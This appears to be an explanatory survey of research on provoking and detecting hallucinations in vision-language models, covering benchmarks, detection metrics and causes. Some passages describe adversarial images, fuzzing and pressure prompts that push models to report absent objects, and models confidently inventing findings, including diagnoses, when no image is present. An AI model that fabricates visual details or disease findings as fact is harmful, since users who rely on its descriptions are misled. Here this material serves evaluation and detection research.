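# Provoking hallucinations on purpose to detect unreliable output in multimodal models

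## What is a hallucination in a multimodal model, and why provoke one?

A multimodal model handles more than one type of data. The main kind is the vision-language model, which takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about medical scans and describe scenes to users who cannot see them. The replies are usually fluent, but some mention things that are not in the image. Researchers call these errors hallucinations.

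One way to predict a multimodal model's hallucinations is to provoke some first. A researcher prompts the model to invent objects for an image, for instance with a leading phrase or an invitation to imagine, and then distrusts those objects if they also appear in the model's ordinary description. This can work only if the errors a model makes when provoked resemble the errors it makes otherwise.

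### From image to words

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) divides a vision-language model into three parts: a vision encoder, a language model and a network that aligns the two. The vision encoder cuts the image into small patches and converts them into a list of vectors, called visual tokens. The aligning network converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for text tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model then processes a single sequence, with the visual tokens first and the user's prompt after them.

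The model writes its answer one token at a time. Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, give the probability of the next token as

$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, X_q, Z_v)$$

where $Z_v$ stands for the visual tokens, $X_q$ for the prompt and $y_{<t}$ for everything the model has already written. Together these three make up the context. The model picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation with the longer context. No step in this loop compares the finished sentence with the image. If a caption has wrongly mentioned a fork, the fork is now part of the context, and every later word depends on it.

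The conditioning happens through attention. At each step the model computes a weight for every earlier token, which determines how much that token contributes to the next prediction. *DEX-AR* (2026) gives the length of the sequence at step *t* as N + T + *t*, for N visual tokens, T prompt tokens and *t* answer tokens. N and T are fixed, so the model's own words make up a growing share of the context as the answer gets longer. The weights on the visual tokens can be laid over the image to form an attention map, which indicates the regions the model drew on for a given word. A model has many layers, each with several sets of weights, so making a single map requires a choice about how to combine them.

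### What counts as a hallucination

Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, define a hallucination as content that the image does not support or that contradicts it. They judge whether a caption is correct, not whether it is complete, so a caption that leaves out a dog in the image contains no hallucination. They also exempt expressions of doubt such as "it looks like", because they consider doubt desirable. The two parts of their definition match an older distinction from research on text generation. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which cannot be confirmed or refuted from the source. If an image shows a red car, "The car is blue" is an intrinsic hallucination, while "The owner has just bought it" is extrinsic,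 even if it happens to be true.

Most authors sort the errors into three kinds. An object hallucination is a mention of something that is not in the image. In examples from *GLSim* (2025), calling a blue car "a red car" is an attribute error, and saying a cat is "on" a table when it is under the table is a relation error. The kinds differ in how many words a warning has to cover. *HalLoc* (2025) labels one word for an object error, the object and its property for an attribute error, and two objects and the link between them for a relation error.

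Object errors are the easiest to label and dominate research on detection, but recent models also handle them best. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that GPT-5.2 hallucinated on 14.5% of their questions about whether something exists, 23.3% of those about attributes and 28.5% of those about relations. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 22.0%, 26.0% and 37.0%. Evidence that a detector catches invented objects therefore covers only the least frequent of the three kinds of error, at least for these questions.

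In a text-only model, a hallucination usually means a factual error, such as a wrong date for a treaty, which a checker has to look outside the conversation to find. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) calls an error against established knowledge a factuality hallucination and an error against the input a faithfulness hallucination. Vision-language models make both. A model that is shown a picture of the Louvre and names the Egyptian pyramids has made a factuality error, while one that describes apples as peaches has made a faithfulness error. Provocation methods try to catch faithfulness errors, for which the input already contains the evidence needed to check the answer.

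### Three reasons to provoke one

An attacker provokes a hallucination to make the model give a wrong answer. *Mirage in the Eyes* (2025) presents one such attack. Its altered images lower the accuracy of several models, and people who rely on the output then receive a false description.

Testers provoke hallucinations to measure how prone a model is to them. GHOST starts from a photograph without a certain object, such as a knife, and adjusts the picture until the model answers "yes" when asked whether the object is there. In one case, the stem of a banana came to resemble the edge of a blade. A separate object detector confirms that the adjusted picture contains no actual knife. The procedure succeeded on 2,816 of 9,423 photographs (about 30%) for Qwen2.5-VL, and human judges agreed in 89% of their responses that the object was absent. Zhou and colleagues use fuzzing, a software-testing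 technique that automatically varies the input in search of failures. Fuzzing raised the hallucination rate from 29.8% to 36.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 28.2% to 34.2% for GPT-5.2. Terminology in this area is loose, and *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (2024) uses "hallucination attacks" for prompts meant to measure hallucination. Such figures describe a model as a whole and do not help a user decide whether the umbrella in a particular caption is real.

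Detecting unreliable output requires a warning about a specific caption. To produce one, the researcher provokes the model separately on the user's own image, keeps only the list of objects the model invented, and compares the ordinary answer with that list. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (Zheng, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduced HalTrapper, a method that works broadly in this way. An attacker or a tester can count any provoked error as a success, but a provoked error is useful as a warning only if it points to a mistake the model also makes without provocation.

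### The argument behind the warning

The reasoning needs three premises:

1. For a given image, the model tends to invent some absent objects rather than others.
2. A context built for the purpose brings those inventions out.
3. What comes out predicts the model's errors on the ordinary prompt.

There is direct evidence for the first. Zheng and colleagues gave three models five different prompts for each image and counted how often the same invented object came back. On average, about 70% of the hallucinated mentions involved an object that appeared under more than one prompt. But recurrence alone does not show that the tendency is specific to the image. Li and colleagues found that roughly half of the objects their models invented were among the ten most common objects in the image collection they used. A model that adds a chair to every indoor scene would also repeat itself across five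 prompts, but the repetition would reveal little about any one picture.

For the argument to work, the second premise must mean that the pressure exposes inventions the model was already inclined to make. It isn't enough for the model to imagine something when told to, since models generally will.

The third premise, transfer, can fail even if the other two hold. Asked what lies beyond the edge of a street photograph, a model may list a bus stop that it would never have claimed to see. It may also name an object that really is in the picture, so that the warning flags a correct word. Zheng and colleagues did find that their scores separate invented from real objects in ordinary captions, though much better for some models than for others. Only tests on ordinary answers can show whether the premise holds, and they require a way to count errors and a way to grade warnings.

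### Counting errors

Suppose a model captions ten photographs and mentions 44 objects, four of which are not in the photographs. One caption mentions two of the absent objects, and two other captions mention one each.

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard measure, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). The per-object score is the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, here 4/44, or 9%. The per-caption score is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object, here 3/10, or 30%. Software matches the words of each caption against labels for 80 kinds of object in COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs.

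CHAIR has known weaknesses. When Li and colleagues changed their prompt to the model LLaVA from "a short caption" to "a brief description", the per-caption score rose from 32.7% to 62.7%, and the captions were longer. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, point to phrases like "a bench for people to sit on", which mentions people without placing any in the scene. CHAIR counts about half of such mentions as hallucinations. This is a concern for provoked text, because a model that has been invited to imagine will often write "perhaps" and "there might be".

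POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), from Li and colleagues, asks yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" instead of using captions. Half the questions are about objects that are present. If the ten photographs get three questions of each sort, and the model answers "yes" for all 30 present objects and for 6 of the 30 absent ones, its accuracy is 54/60, or 90%. The absent objects are drawn at random, chosen from the most common objects in the collection, or, in the "adversarial" version, chosen because they often appear alongside objects in the picture. On the random version, the original LLaVA answered "yes" 95% of the time and scored 54%, barely above guessing. When *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the COCO annotations behind the benchmark, the ranking of models changed.

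*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 1,004 images that tests both captions and answers to yes/no questions, including questions about attributes and relations. It also reports how many of the real objects a caption covers, since a model could otherwise lower its CHAIR score by writing very little. For each image, annotators listed absent objects that a model would be likely to hallucinate. In LLaVA-1.5's captions, 7.8% of the mentioned objects were absent, and 4.2% were on that list, so the annotators had predicted about half of the hallucinated objects. This result, obtained without provoking the model, is some of the better support for the first premise.

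### Grading a warning

A detector scores each mentioned object by how suspicious it is. In a ranking of the 44 objects from most to least suspicious, the four invented ones might come 1st, 4th, 9th and 16th.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen correct object. With 4 hallucinations and 40 correct objects, there are 4 × 40 = 160 pairs to compare. The hallucinations have 0, 2, 6 and 12 correct objects scoring above them, so the detector ranks 20 pairs incorrectly and 140 correctly. Its AUROC is 140/160 = 87.5%, compared with 50% for random scoring.

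The true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate is the share of hallucinations the detector catches when it may flag only 5% of the correct objects. With 40 correct objects, that allows two false alarms, which puts the cut-off after place 4. By then the detector has caught two of the four hallucinations, or 50%.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes precision, the share of flagged objects that really are hallucinations. As the detector goes down the list, precision is 1/1 at the first hallucination, 2/4 at the second, 3/9 at the third and 4/16 at the last. The average of these four values, 52%, is a common estimate of the area. Chance level is the share of hallucinations among all mentions, which is 9% here.

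AUROC alone can make a detector look better than it is, because it averages over every possible cut-off, including ones that would flag half of a caption. Zheng and colleagues tested two simple scores on LLaVA-1.5. One was based only on how far into the caption an object appears, and the other on the model's top raw score for the word. Position had the higher AUROC, 70.7% against 64.0%. But at a 5% false positive rate, position caught 4.3% of the hallucinations, fewer than random flagging would, while the raw score caught 13.0%.

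If a detector's true and false positive rates stay the same, its warnings become less reliable as hallucinations become rarer. Hsu and colleagues found that 28.2% of the objects LLaVA-1.5 asserted were hallucinated, against 5.7% to 8.9% for four newer models. A detector that catches half of all hallucinations at a 5% false positive rate would raise 141 correct alarms and 36 false ones per thousand objects asserted by LLaVA-1.5. At a hallucination rate of 5.7%, it would raise about 28 correct alarms and 47 false ones, so most of its warnings would be wrong.

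AUPRC depends partly on how common hallucinations are. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tested GLSim, a detector that compares a word's internal representation with those of the image and the prompt, on several models. GLSim's AUROC was similar on LLaVA-1.5-7B (83.5%) and Gemma-4-E4B (80.2%). Its AUPRC was 60.7% on LLaVA, where 25% of the objects were hallucinated, and 40.5% on Gemma, where 15% were.

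## Which contexts make multimodal models hallucinate?

Researchers provoke hallucinations by changing the prompt or the image. They ask about things that are not in the image, demand an answer more forcefully, hint at false answers, load the prompt with detail or write prompts that compete with the image. They also crop the image, alter it in other ways or leave it out.

In 2023 Yao and colleagues likened the hallucinations of text-only models to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They reliably produced hallucinations with prompts unlike those in ordinary use. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that such settings are often unrealistic and do not reflect how models behave with typical users. This objection matters because a detector has to warn about ordinary answers, but it applies to some provocations much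 more than to others.

### Questions with a false premise

For *HaloQuest*, Wang, Bingham and colleagues (2024) collected 7,748 questions about photographs and computer-generated pictures. Many had a false premise, such as asking the color of a bus when the picture shows no bus. The researchers asked crowdworkers to write one question that the picture could not answer and one about a subtle but visible detail. Language models supplied more questions, and human reviewers discarded or rewrote those that seemed too easy. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA handled 2% of the false-premise questions correctly and 31% of the visually difficult ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest model in the test, was tested only on pictures without people. It did better on false-premise questions (80%) than on visually difficult ones (57%).

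More recent models still accept a false premise if the absent object resembles something in the picture. For each of 258 photographs, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, paired a visible object, such as a newspaper, with an absent look-alike, such as a magazine. Ten models answered four questions about each photograph. On average they were right

- 97% of the time on whether the newspaper was there,
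- 78% of the time on whether the magazine was there,
- 73% of the time when the question took an unrelated absent object for granted, for instance by asking where it was,
- 44% of the time when the question took the magazine for granted.

The design draws on 1975 work by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus. She found that people were more likely to report having seen an object if they had earlier answered a question that assumed it was there.

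The models were less accurate when they reasoned, meaning that they wrote out intermediate steps before answering. Five of the ten had a reasoning mode, and when the researchers switched it on, their average accuracy on the last question fell from 61% to 40%. Qwen3.5-Plus, the best of the ten, fell from 75% to 37%. Wang, Cui and colleagues suggest that the models keep the false premise as they reason and come to treat weak visual cues as support for it. That would fit how these models generate text, because the reasoning becomes part of the context for the answer. One weakness of the benchmark is that Qwen3.5-Plus also chose the object pairs for their resemblance, so some of the labels may be disputable.

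### Illegible targets and rising pressure

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Tone Matters*, kept the picture fixed and varied how hard the prompt pushed. Their test set, Ghost-100, had 600 synthetic images in six categories. Each image lacks the one detail that the prompt requests. The name on a badge is a blur, for example, or a clock has no hands, so any specific name or time is an invention. For a badge, the five prompts are:

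1. a yes/no question about whether the name is clearly visible;
2. a polite request to try to transcribe it;
3. an instruction to transcribe it accurately;
4. a statement that the model is required to transcribe it;
5. an order to give the name immediately, "without refusal, explanation, or deviation".

Three open models (MiniCPM-V 2.6, Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B) each produced 3,000 answers. Human annotators decided which answers were hallucinations. GPT-4o-mini, which was not given the images, graded severity from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (an elaborate fabrication).

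Hallucination rates rose sharply from the first prompt to the second in all three models, but further pressure did not always raise them. The rate fell at the third prompt for Qwen3-VL-8B, at the fourth for Qwen2-VL-7B and at the fifth for MiniCPM-V. Hong and colleagues think that forceful language can trigger the refusals that models learn in safety training, while rigid but civil demands do not.

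Their printed examples can be interpreted in other ways. The first prompt is a yes-or-no question and the second is a request for a transcription, so the jump between them may come from the change of task rather than the tone. In one answer to the fifth prompt, the model declines to disclose the name on the badge for privacy reasons. Under their rules a refusal is not a hallucination, but this one implies that there is a name to disclose. In another example, the model correctly answers the first prompt by saying that the time is not clearly visible, but it responds to the stronger third prompt with a stock answer, that the clock shows about 10:10. Its answer to the fourth prompt adds that watches in advertisements are often set to this time.

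In *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set to 800 images and tested nine open models. For six of them, the average hallucination rate over the five prompts ranged from 27% (Qwen3-VL-8B) to 48% (Llama-3.2-Vision-11B). The published figures for the other three are inconsistent. The text and table give different rates for InternVL2.5-8B (3% or 14%) and DeepSeek-VL-7B (62% or 52%), and the spread given for Gemma-4-E4B is too large to be possible for five rates that average 2%.

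The 200 new images show scenes that imply an object without containing it, and the prompt asks whether the object is present. Several models almost never hallucinated on these images, whatever the pressure, but were still highly susceptible when asked to read a name or a time. How a model responds to pressure when reading names may therefore be a poor predictor of whether it will invent objects.

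Researchers often use absent targets because the labels are then known in advance. With an ordinary photograph, someone has to decide whether a smudge on the shelf is a cup, but if a badge is designed to be illegible, any name the model gives is wrong. Image generators do not always follow instructions, however, so some images may not fit the design. When Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check their 800 images, 717 met all the criteria.

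The drawback is that few users would send such an input. Most people who ask a model for the time, for example, have photographed a clock with hands. A set containing only unanswerable requests also cannot penalize a model that refuses everything. Ghost-100 is of little use by itself for testing a detector, because AUROC compares hallucinations with correct items, and the set contains no names for a model to read correctly.

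### Prompts that compete with the image

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, tried to separate the influence of text from failures to recognize objects. Their benchmark, HalluScope, attaches three objects to each COCO photograph: one that is present, one that is absent and unrelated to the scene, and one that is absent but plausible. To find the plausible one, they use pointwise mutual information,

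$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

which is high when objects *a* and *b* appear together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. They add up each absent object's values with the objects in the picture and take the highest total. For a baseball scene with a bat, a belt and sunglasses, the result was a baseball cap. A plain question then asks whether the image contains a baseball cap, and a presupposing question asks which logo is on the batter's cap.

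The percentages of correct answers for three models were:

| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Plausible absent object | Plausible absent object, presupposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.9 | 89.2 | 58.5 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.3 | 96.6 | 85.3 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.1 | 95.2 | 80.7 | 64.4 |

The newer Qwen3-VL rejected 82% of the false presuppositions.

Every image comes with all four questions, so the difference between the last two columns is a lower limit on how often the wording alone changed whether the answer was right. LLaVA-1.5 answered correctly on 58.5% of images when the question was plain and on 5.9% when it presupposed the object. On more than half of the images, then, it correctly denied the object in one answer and treated it as present in the other. For Qwen2.5-VL, the same subtraction gives at least 16%. This weakens the second premise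 of the detection argument, that pressure exposes inventions the model was already inclined to make, because in these cases the presupposition itself seems to have caused the invention. It doesn't refute the premise, since a model that correctly answers "no" might still mention the cap in a caption.

Khayatan and colleagues also compared training methods, and one result bears on the third premise, transfer. After training with a method called SENTINEL, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 53% to 9%, but the share of false presuppositions it rejected did not improve (5.9% before, 4.8% after). A model can evidently lose most of its spontaneous object hallucinations and remain just as easy to mislead. Their own method trains on both kinds of error and reduced both. With the stronger version of that method, LLaVA-1.5 rejected 85% of false presuppositions,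 but its accuracy on objects that were in the picture dropped from 95% to 84%.

### Altered images

GHOST, which adjusts a photograph until the model reports an absent object, had similar success rates for LLaVA-v1.6 (28%) and for GLM-4.1V-Thinking (32%), which reasons before it answers. Many of the images also misled models that were not used to make them. GPT-4o wrongly reported the object in 66.5% of the images built for Qwen2.5-VL, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 58.6%. For images built for LLaVA-v1.6, the rates were lower, between 43% and 54% depending on the model.

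Yazdan Parast and colleagues take this as a sign that different models share the same weaknesses. Some of the cues may simply be persuasive, even to people, since about 14% of human responses to the images built for Qwen2.5-VL did not confirm that the object was absent.

Unaltered photographs with the same effect seem to be rare, or at least hard to find. DASH, an earlier method that searches for them, found at most 57 among 118,000 COCO images for Qwen2.5-VL, although it was designed for a far larger collection.

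A small training experiment suggests that the errors GHOST's images provoke have something in common with spontaneous ones. After the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL on these images, its accuracy on POPE rose from 88.7% to 93.2%, and the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 3.8% to 2.9%. The training set also included pictures that did contain the object, so the training did not just reward the answer "no". But the improvement in captions is less than one percentage point, and an overall gain does not show that the model would invent the same object in the original picture as in the altered one.

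### No image at all

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about a picture without giving them the picture. On average, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models they tested described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added the kind of instructions common in benchmark testing, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The researchers call this a mirage rather than a hallucination because the model makes up the whole input, not just a detail in it. A failed upload also leaves a model with a question and no picture.

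In medicine, the made-up findings tended toward disease. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing image, including a chest X-ray, a brain scan and a photograph of skin, and repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent single outcomes, but diseases were more frequent in total. Common diagnoses included melanoma and a form of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

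What a model invents without an image can reflect only the question and the model's general habits. These inventions would be much the same for every patient, so listing them could not meet the first premise, which requires a tendency specific to the image. Comparing answers given with and without the image may be more useful. Asadi and colleagues propose that a model whose answers hardly change when the image is removed is not relying on the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) applies this idea to individual answers. It labels an answer given with the image as suspect by comparing it with the answer to the same question without the image, then tests whether a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, can recover the label.

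An unchanged answer is only indirect evidence of a mistake, because the picture may confirm what the question already suggested. Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models on six benchmarks, two of which use video, and found that the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without the images or video. A detector that flagged every unchanged answer would therefore flag many correct ones.

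*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tests models on blank images and on images of the right kind that are not the one in question. It finds the second case, which is closer to ordinary use, harder to handle. Training eliminated invented descriptions of blank images, but some remained for the wrong images, and the trained model also declined to answer about some valid ones.

### Sound and video

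In models that process both video and sound, the video can cause errors about the soundtrack. For example, a model might report barking only because the video shows a dog. *CAD* (2026) describes two benchmarks for such errors. AVHBench tests for sounds hallucinated from the video and visual content hallucinated from the sound. CMM tests whether one channel dominates the others, including cases where the model follows common language patterns that contradict the video and sound.

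*MAD* (2026) gives more weight to the channel that a question concerns, so the picture has less influence on answers about sound. With this correction, VideoLLaMA2-AV answered 81.3% of CMM correctly. The largest improvement the paper highlights for that model was 9.3%, on questions where the visual channel tends to dominate. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy improved by 3.7% on questions about visual content that models invent from sound.

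### Errors that need no provocation

Khayatan and colleagues conclude that hallucinations in current models come mainly from text rather than poor perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Across all the models, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text.

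The share depends on the choice of questions, since the researchers built the set from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests intuitive visual reasoning, gives a lower figure, attributing 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models to perception and 41% to inferences about things not directly visible. The two most common faults were missing a decisive visual cue (21%) and misidentifying an object, a person or a role (20%).

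Much of the disagreement with Khayatan and colleagues comes from differences between the test questions. HalluScope's plain questions are about whether an object is in the picture, and models answer these well unless the object is a plausible one. One of the questions from Kelly and colleagues is how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam. A model that miscounts the mugs mentions only objects that are there, so a list of provoked objects would not reveal the mistake.

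## Why does context lead a model to invent objects?

Even without a misleading prompt, a model may invent objects when a user simply asks for a detailed description, and these objects tend to appear late in the answer. HalTrapper is based on an explanation of this pattern by Zheng and colleagues, who argue that hallucinations become more frequent because of what the context contains, not merely because the answer gets longer.

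### Late objects and accumulated error

*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2023) measured an object's position by dividing its place in the caption by the caption's length, so an object at word 80 of a 100-word caption scores 0.8. Hallucinated objects clustered near the end. The researchers suggested that a model follows the image closely at first, then strays from it as earlier mistakes and uncertain choices accumulate in its context. On this account, a model that has wrongly mentioned a fork becomes more likely to add a knife. Zheng and colleagues found the same clustering when LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4 captioned 500 COCO images.

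There is good evidence that errors lead to more errors. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed hallucinated objects from the second sentence of captions and let the model continue. The later sentences then contained fewer hallucinated objects and more real ones. Correcting the third sentence had a similar effect.

In *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) planted a false description of the image in the conversation, as if the model had written it, and then asked about the false detail. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 71% of the questions correctly with no description, 89% after a true description, 65% after an exchange unrelated to the image, and 15% after a false description. The unrelated exchange did little harm, so the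 damage came from the content of the added text, not its length. GPT-4V was much harder to mislead, and its accuracy fell only from 60% to 52%. The benchmark *MM-Snowball* (2026) covers the same effect in longer dialogues, where the false information may come from the user or from the model's own earlier answers.

In the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, however, ChatGPT wrote the false descriptions, and each question was about the detail that the description had falsified. The result shows models repeating an error rather than inventing a new object because of an old one. Accumulated error also cannot explain the first mistake in a caption, only later ones.

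### Making hallucinations come earlier

Zheng and colleagues changed the context to test whether hallucinations would shift position in the caption. They used only 50 COCO images because someone had to relabel the altered pictures by hand. In one test, they cropped each image to a central square with about a third of the original area. In the other, they kept the whole image, added a two-sentence description of it to the prompt, and asked the model for other details. Both changes made hallucinations appear earlier in the caption.

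Adding true statements also makes a prompt longer, so a follow-up experiment kept every prompt at four sentences. Each prompt contained zero, one or two true statements about the image, and filler such as "It doesn't have to be important" made up the rest. The more true statements a prompt contained, the earlier hallucinations appeared on average.

If hallucinations depended only on how much the model had already written, neither change should have affected them. Length is therefore not the whole cause, although 50 images is a small sample. Early mistakes can still make later ones more likely, so this doesn't refute Peng and colleagues.

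It is less clear how the changes had their effect. One possibility is that the added facts changed the order in which the model described things. Chen and colleagues suggest that models usually mention large, obvious objects first and small ones, which are harder to recognize, later. When they asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to begin with the smallest or hardest-to-see things, hallucinations came much earlier. Zheng and colleagues' prompts may have had a similar effect. If the user already knows about the dog and the sofa, the "other details" are mostly small things. Keeping the prompts at four sentences doesn't rule this out, because the prompt without any facts asks for a description of the image, while the others ask for other details.

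The added text, though true, may also have drawn attention away from the image. In *GEASS*, Li and Zhang (2026) gave models their own captions along with the image and then asked questions. For a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B trained to reason, accuracy on questions about small objects fell from 68% to 58%. Three other texts of the same length (neutral filler, a caption of a different image, and the original caption with its words shuffled) lowered it only to between 65% and 66%. Attention maps showed that two models attended less to the image when the caption was present, and especially to the object in question. Shifting attention back toward the image restored much of the lost accuracy. The caption helped with questions about the scene as a whole, but it hurt accuracy when it left out what the question was about, as captions often do with small objects.

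Neither explanation fits the cropped images as well, but cropping may cause many reasonable guesses to count as hallucinations. If a crop keeps a plate and cuts off the fork beside it, a model that mentions a fork has correctly guessed what was in the original scene, but it has hallucinated according to the new labels.

### Coherence: new content without repetition

Zheng and colleagues propose two mechanisms, which they call coherence and completeness. Coherence means that each new sentence has to fit what the model has already written without repeating it. Fitting the earlier text keeps attention on the regions already described, while avoiding repetition pushes it elsewhere. They think this conflict scatters the model's attention across the image, and that the model then names something that isn't there.

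Their evidence comes from comparing attention maps within a caption. The similarity of two maps *A* and *B*, each treated as a list of weights, is the cosine

$$\text{sim}(A,B) = \frac{A \cdot B}{\lVert A \rVert \, \lVert B \rVert}$$

which is 1 when the weights have the same pattern and 0 when the maps have no patch in common. A real bed and a real lamp usually occupy different parts of a picture, so their maps should differ. Pairs of hallucinated objects had more similar maps than pairs of real ones, and in the printed examples the maps of hallucinated objects are diffuse.

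Invented objects would probably show this similarity whatever their cause, because an absent fork has no region in the image for the model to attend to. The similarity may therefore be useful for detecting invented objects, as HalTrapper uses it, but of little help in explaining why the model invented them.

A word's position in the caption could also explain some of the similarity between attention maps. In *Visual Attention Never Fades*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) analyzed 3,000 captions by LLaVA-1.5. As a caption got longer, the share of attention on the image dropped sharply. In their examples, the remaining image attention increasingly focused on the same few patches, which were often unrelated to the text. Any two words late in a caption might therefore have similar maps, and hallucinated objects mostly appear late.

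*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing image attention without accounting for a word's position in the caption can mislead. In LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions, real objects received more image attention on average than hallucinated ones. But among words at the same position, hallucinated objects usually received as much attention or more. The overall average was higher for real objects because they tend to appear early, when all words receive more image attention. Whether a word was the first mention of its object also mattered, and among first mentions the difference between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared.

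Zohrabi and colleagues measured the amount of attention, whereas Zheng and colleagues compared its pattern, so one result does not overturn the other. A fairer test of coherence would compare pairs of real and hallucinated objects at similar positions. It would also vary the supposed conflict, for instance by telling the model that it may repeat itself.

### Completeness: running out of things to describe

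A detailed description is supposed to cover the picture and read like a finished text. Under the completeness hypothesis, a model that runs out of objects it recognizes before the description seems finished extrapolates others from the scene. This accounts for both experiments with altered context. Cropping leaves fewer objects in the image, and facts in the prompt already mention some of the objects, so in both cases the model runs out sooner.

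The point at which a model stops writing seems to depend on how much of the visible content its text already covers, and *Less is More* (Yue, Zhang and Jin, 2024) provides independent evidence of this. The researchers gave captions to LLaVA-1.5-7B and measured, after each sentence, the probability of the special marker that a model produces to end its answer. The marker became less likely when they attached a second, unrelated picture to the image or hid the first 30 tokens of the caption, and more likely when they obscured the image with noise.

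Zheng and colleagues' hypothesis predicts that a model will start to extrapolate when it has less to recognize, but with noise the model became more inclined to stop. Yue and colleagues blame the captions used in training, which often describe more than the model can make out, so the model learns to keep writing. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B further training that no longer discouraged it from stopping early. Its captions became 24% shorter, and the share with at least one hallucinated object fell from 50% to 37%, while the share of real objects that the captions covered fell only from 77% to 74%. A habit of writing at a certain length could therefore explain much of what Zheng and colleagues attribute to completeness.

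The corrected captions of Peng and colleagues also fit the hypothesis poorly. Removing an invented object from the second sentence does not give the model more real objects to describe, so if a shortage of real objects were the only cause, later sentences should have contained just as many invented ones, but they contained fewer.

Zheng and colleagues also predict that extrapolation depends on the image, so a model should invent the same objects when the prompt changes. In their test with five prompts per image, only about 30% of the hallucinated mentions were one-offs, meaning the object appeared under a single prompt. They counted every mention, which makes the share of one-offs lower than if they had counted each object once. Suppose a model invents a chair under all five prompts, and a cup, a book and a lamp under one prompt each. One-offs make up three of the eight mentions (38%) but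 three of the four objects (75%).

The same arithmetic limits their result. If 30% of a model's hallucinated mentions are of objects that appear under only one of the five prompts, those objects make up 46% of the distinct objects it invents if every other object appears twice, and 68% if every other object appears five times. So roughly half to two-thirds of the objects a model invents for an image may appear under just one prompt. The recurring objects are more promising for a warning, but identifying them takes more than one provocation.

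Recurring inventions do not show that completeness is the cause, because a fixed habit, such as adding a chair to every indoor scene, would also make them recur. Comparing how often inventions recur for the same image with how often they recur for other images of similar scenes would help separate the two explanations.

### Language priors and co-occurrence

An older explanation is that models rely on language priors, which are expectations about the next word based on text alone. Many of these expectations form because certain objects often appear together in training data. After "plate", for example, "fork" is a likely word whether or not the picture shows a fork.

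Zhou, Cui and colleagues measured the association between objects *a* and *b* as

$$\frac{|S(a) \cap S(b)|}{|S(a)| + |S(b)|}$$

where *S(a)* is the set of captions that mention *a*. They added up these values for each invented object and the other objects in its caption, and found higher totals in captions with hallucinations than in captions without. As printed, though, the formula sums only over invented objects, so a caption without any would automatically score zero. The HalluScope results from Khayatan and colleagues are better evidence, because LLaVA-1.5 wrongly accepted absent objects far more often when they were plausible in the scene.

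*Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) sorts the words in captions for 500 COCO images by how much they depend on the image. Hallucinations were more frequent in and around words that hardly depended on it, and often involved objects that commonly appear together. The paper concludes that such errors come mainly from language generation rather than from a failure to extract visual information. But when training emphasized the words that depended most on the image, the model hallucinated more, though it also recognized more objects.

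*Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) examines individual attention heads, the separate sets of weights in each layer. Masking an object's region lowered one head's attention to the image from 0.264 to 0.206, and another head strengthened its links to the current mention and the words just before it. The model could then continue fluently and confidently without the visual evidence.

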